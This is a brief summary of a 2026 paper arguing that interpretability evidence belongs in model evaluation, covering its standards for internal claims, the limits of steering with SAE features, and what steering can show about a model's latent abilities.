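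In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that internal evidence could become a regular part of evaluation, because two models can get the same score by very different means. They ask that claims about a model's internals be falsifiable (some experiment could prove them wrong), reproducible (they hold up across runs and kinds of input) and predictive (they can be used to predict how the model will behave in new situations). None of the four families of methods they assess meets all three standards. They rate SAEs as failing on reproducibility and "maybe" meeting the other two.

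They doubt steering with SAE features because changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause. They cite a refusal feature that researchers identified on text in chat format but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

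These problems weaken claims about mechanism more than claims about hidden ability. If steering with a feature makes a model solve new problems that it otherwise fails, the model's weights contain much of what is needed, even if other features would have worked as well. But if steering brings out correct answers on one kind of problem and not on a similar one, it is evidence of only a narrow ability. If steering doesn't bring out the ability at all, the model may still have it, because the researchers may have steered in the wrong direction.
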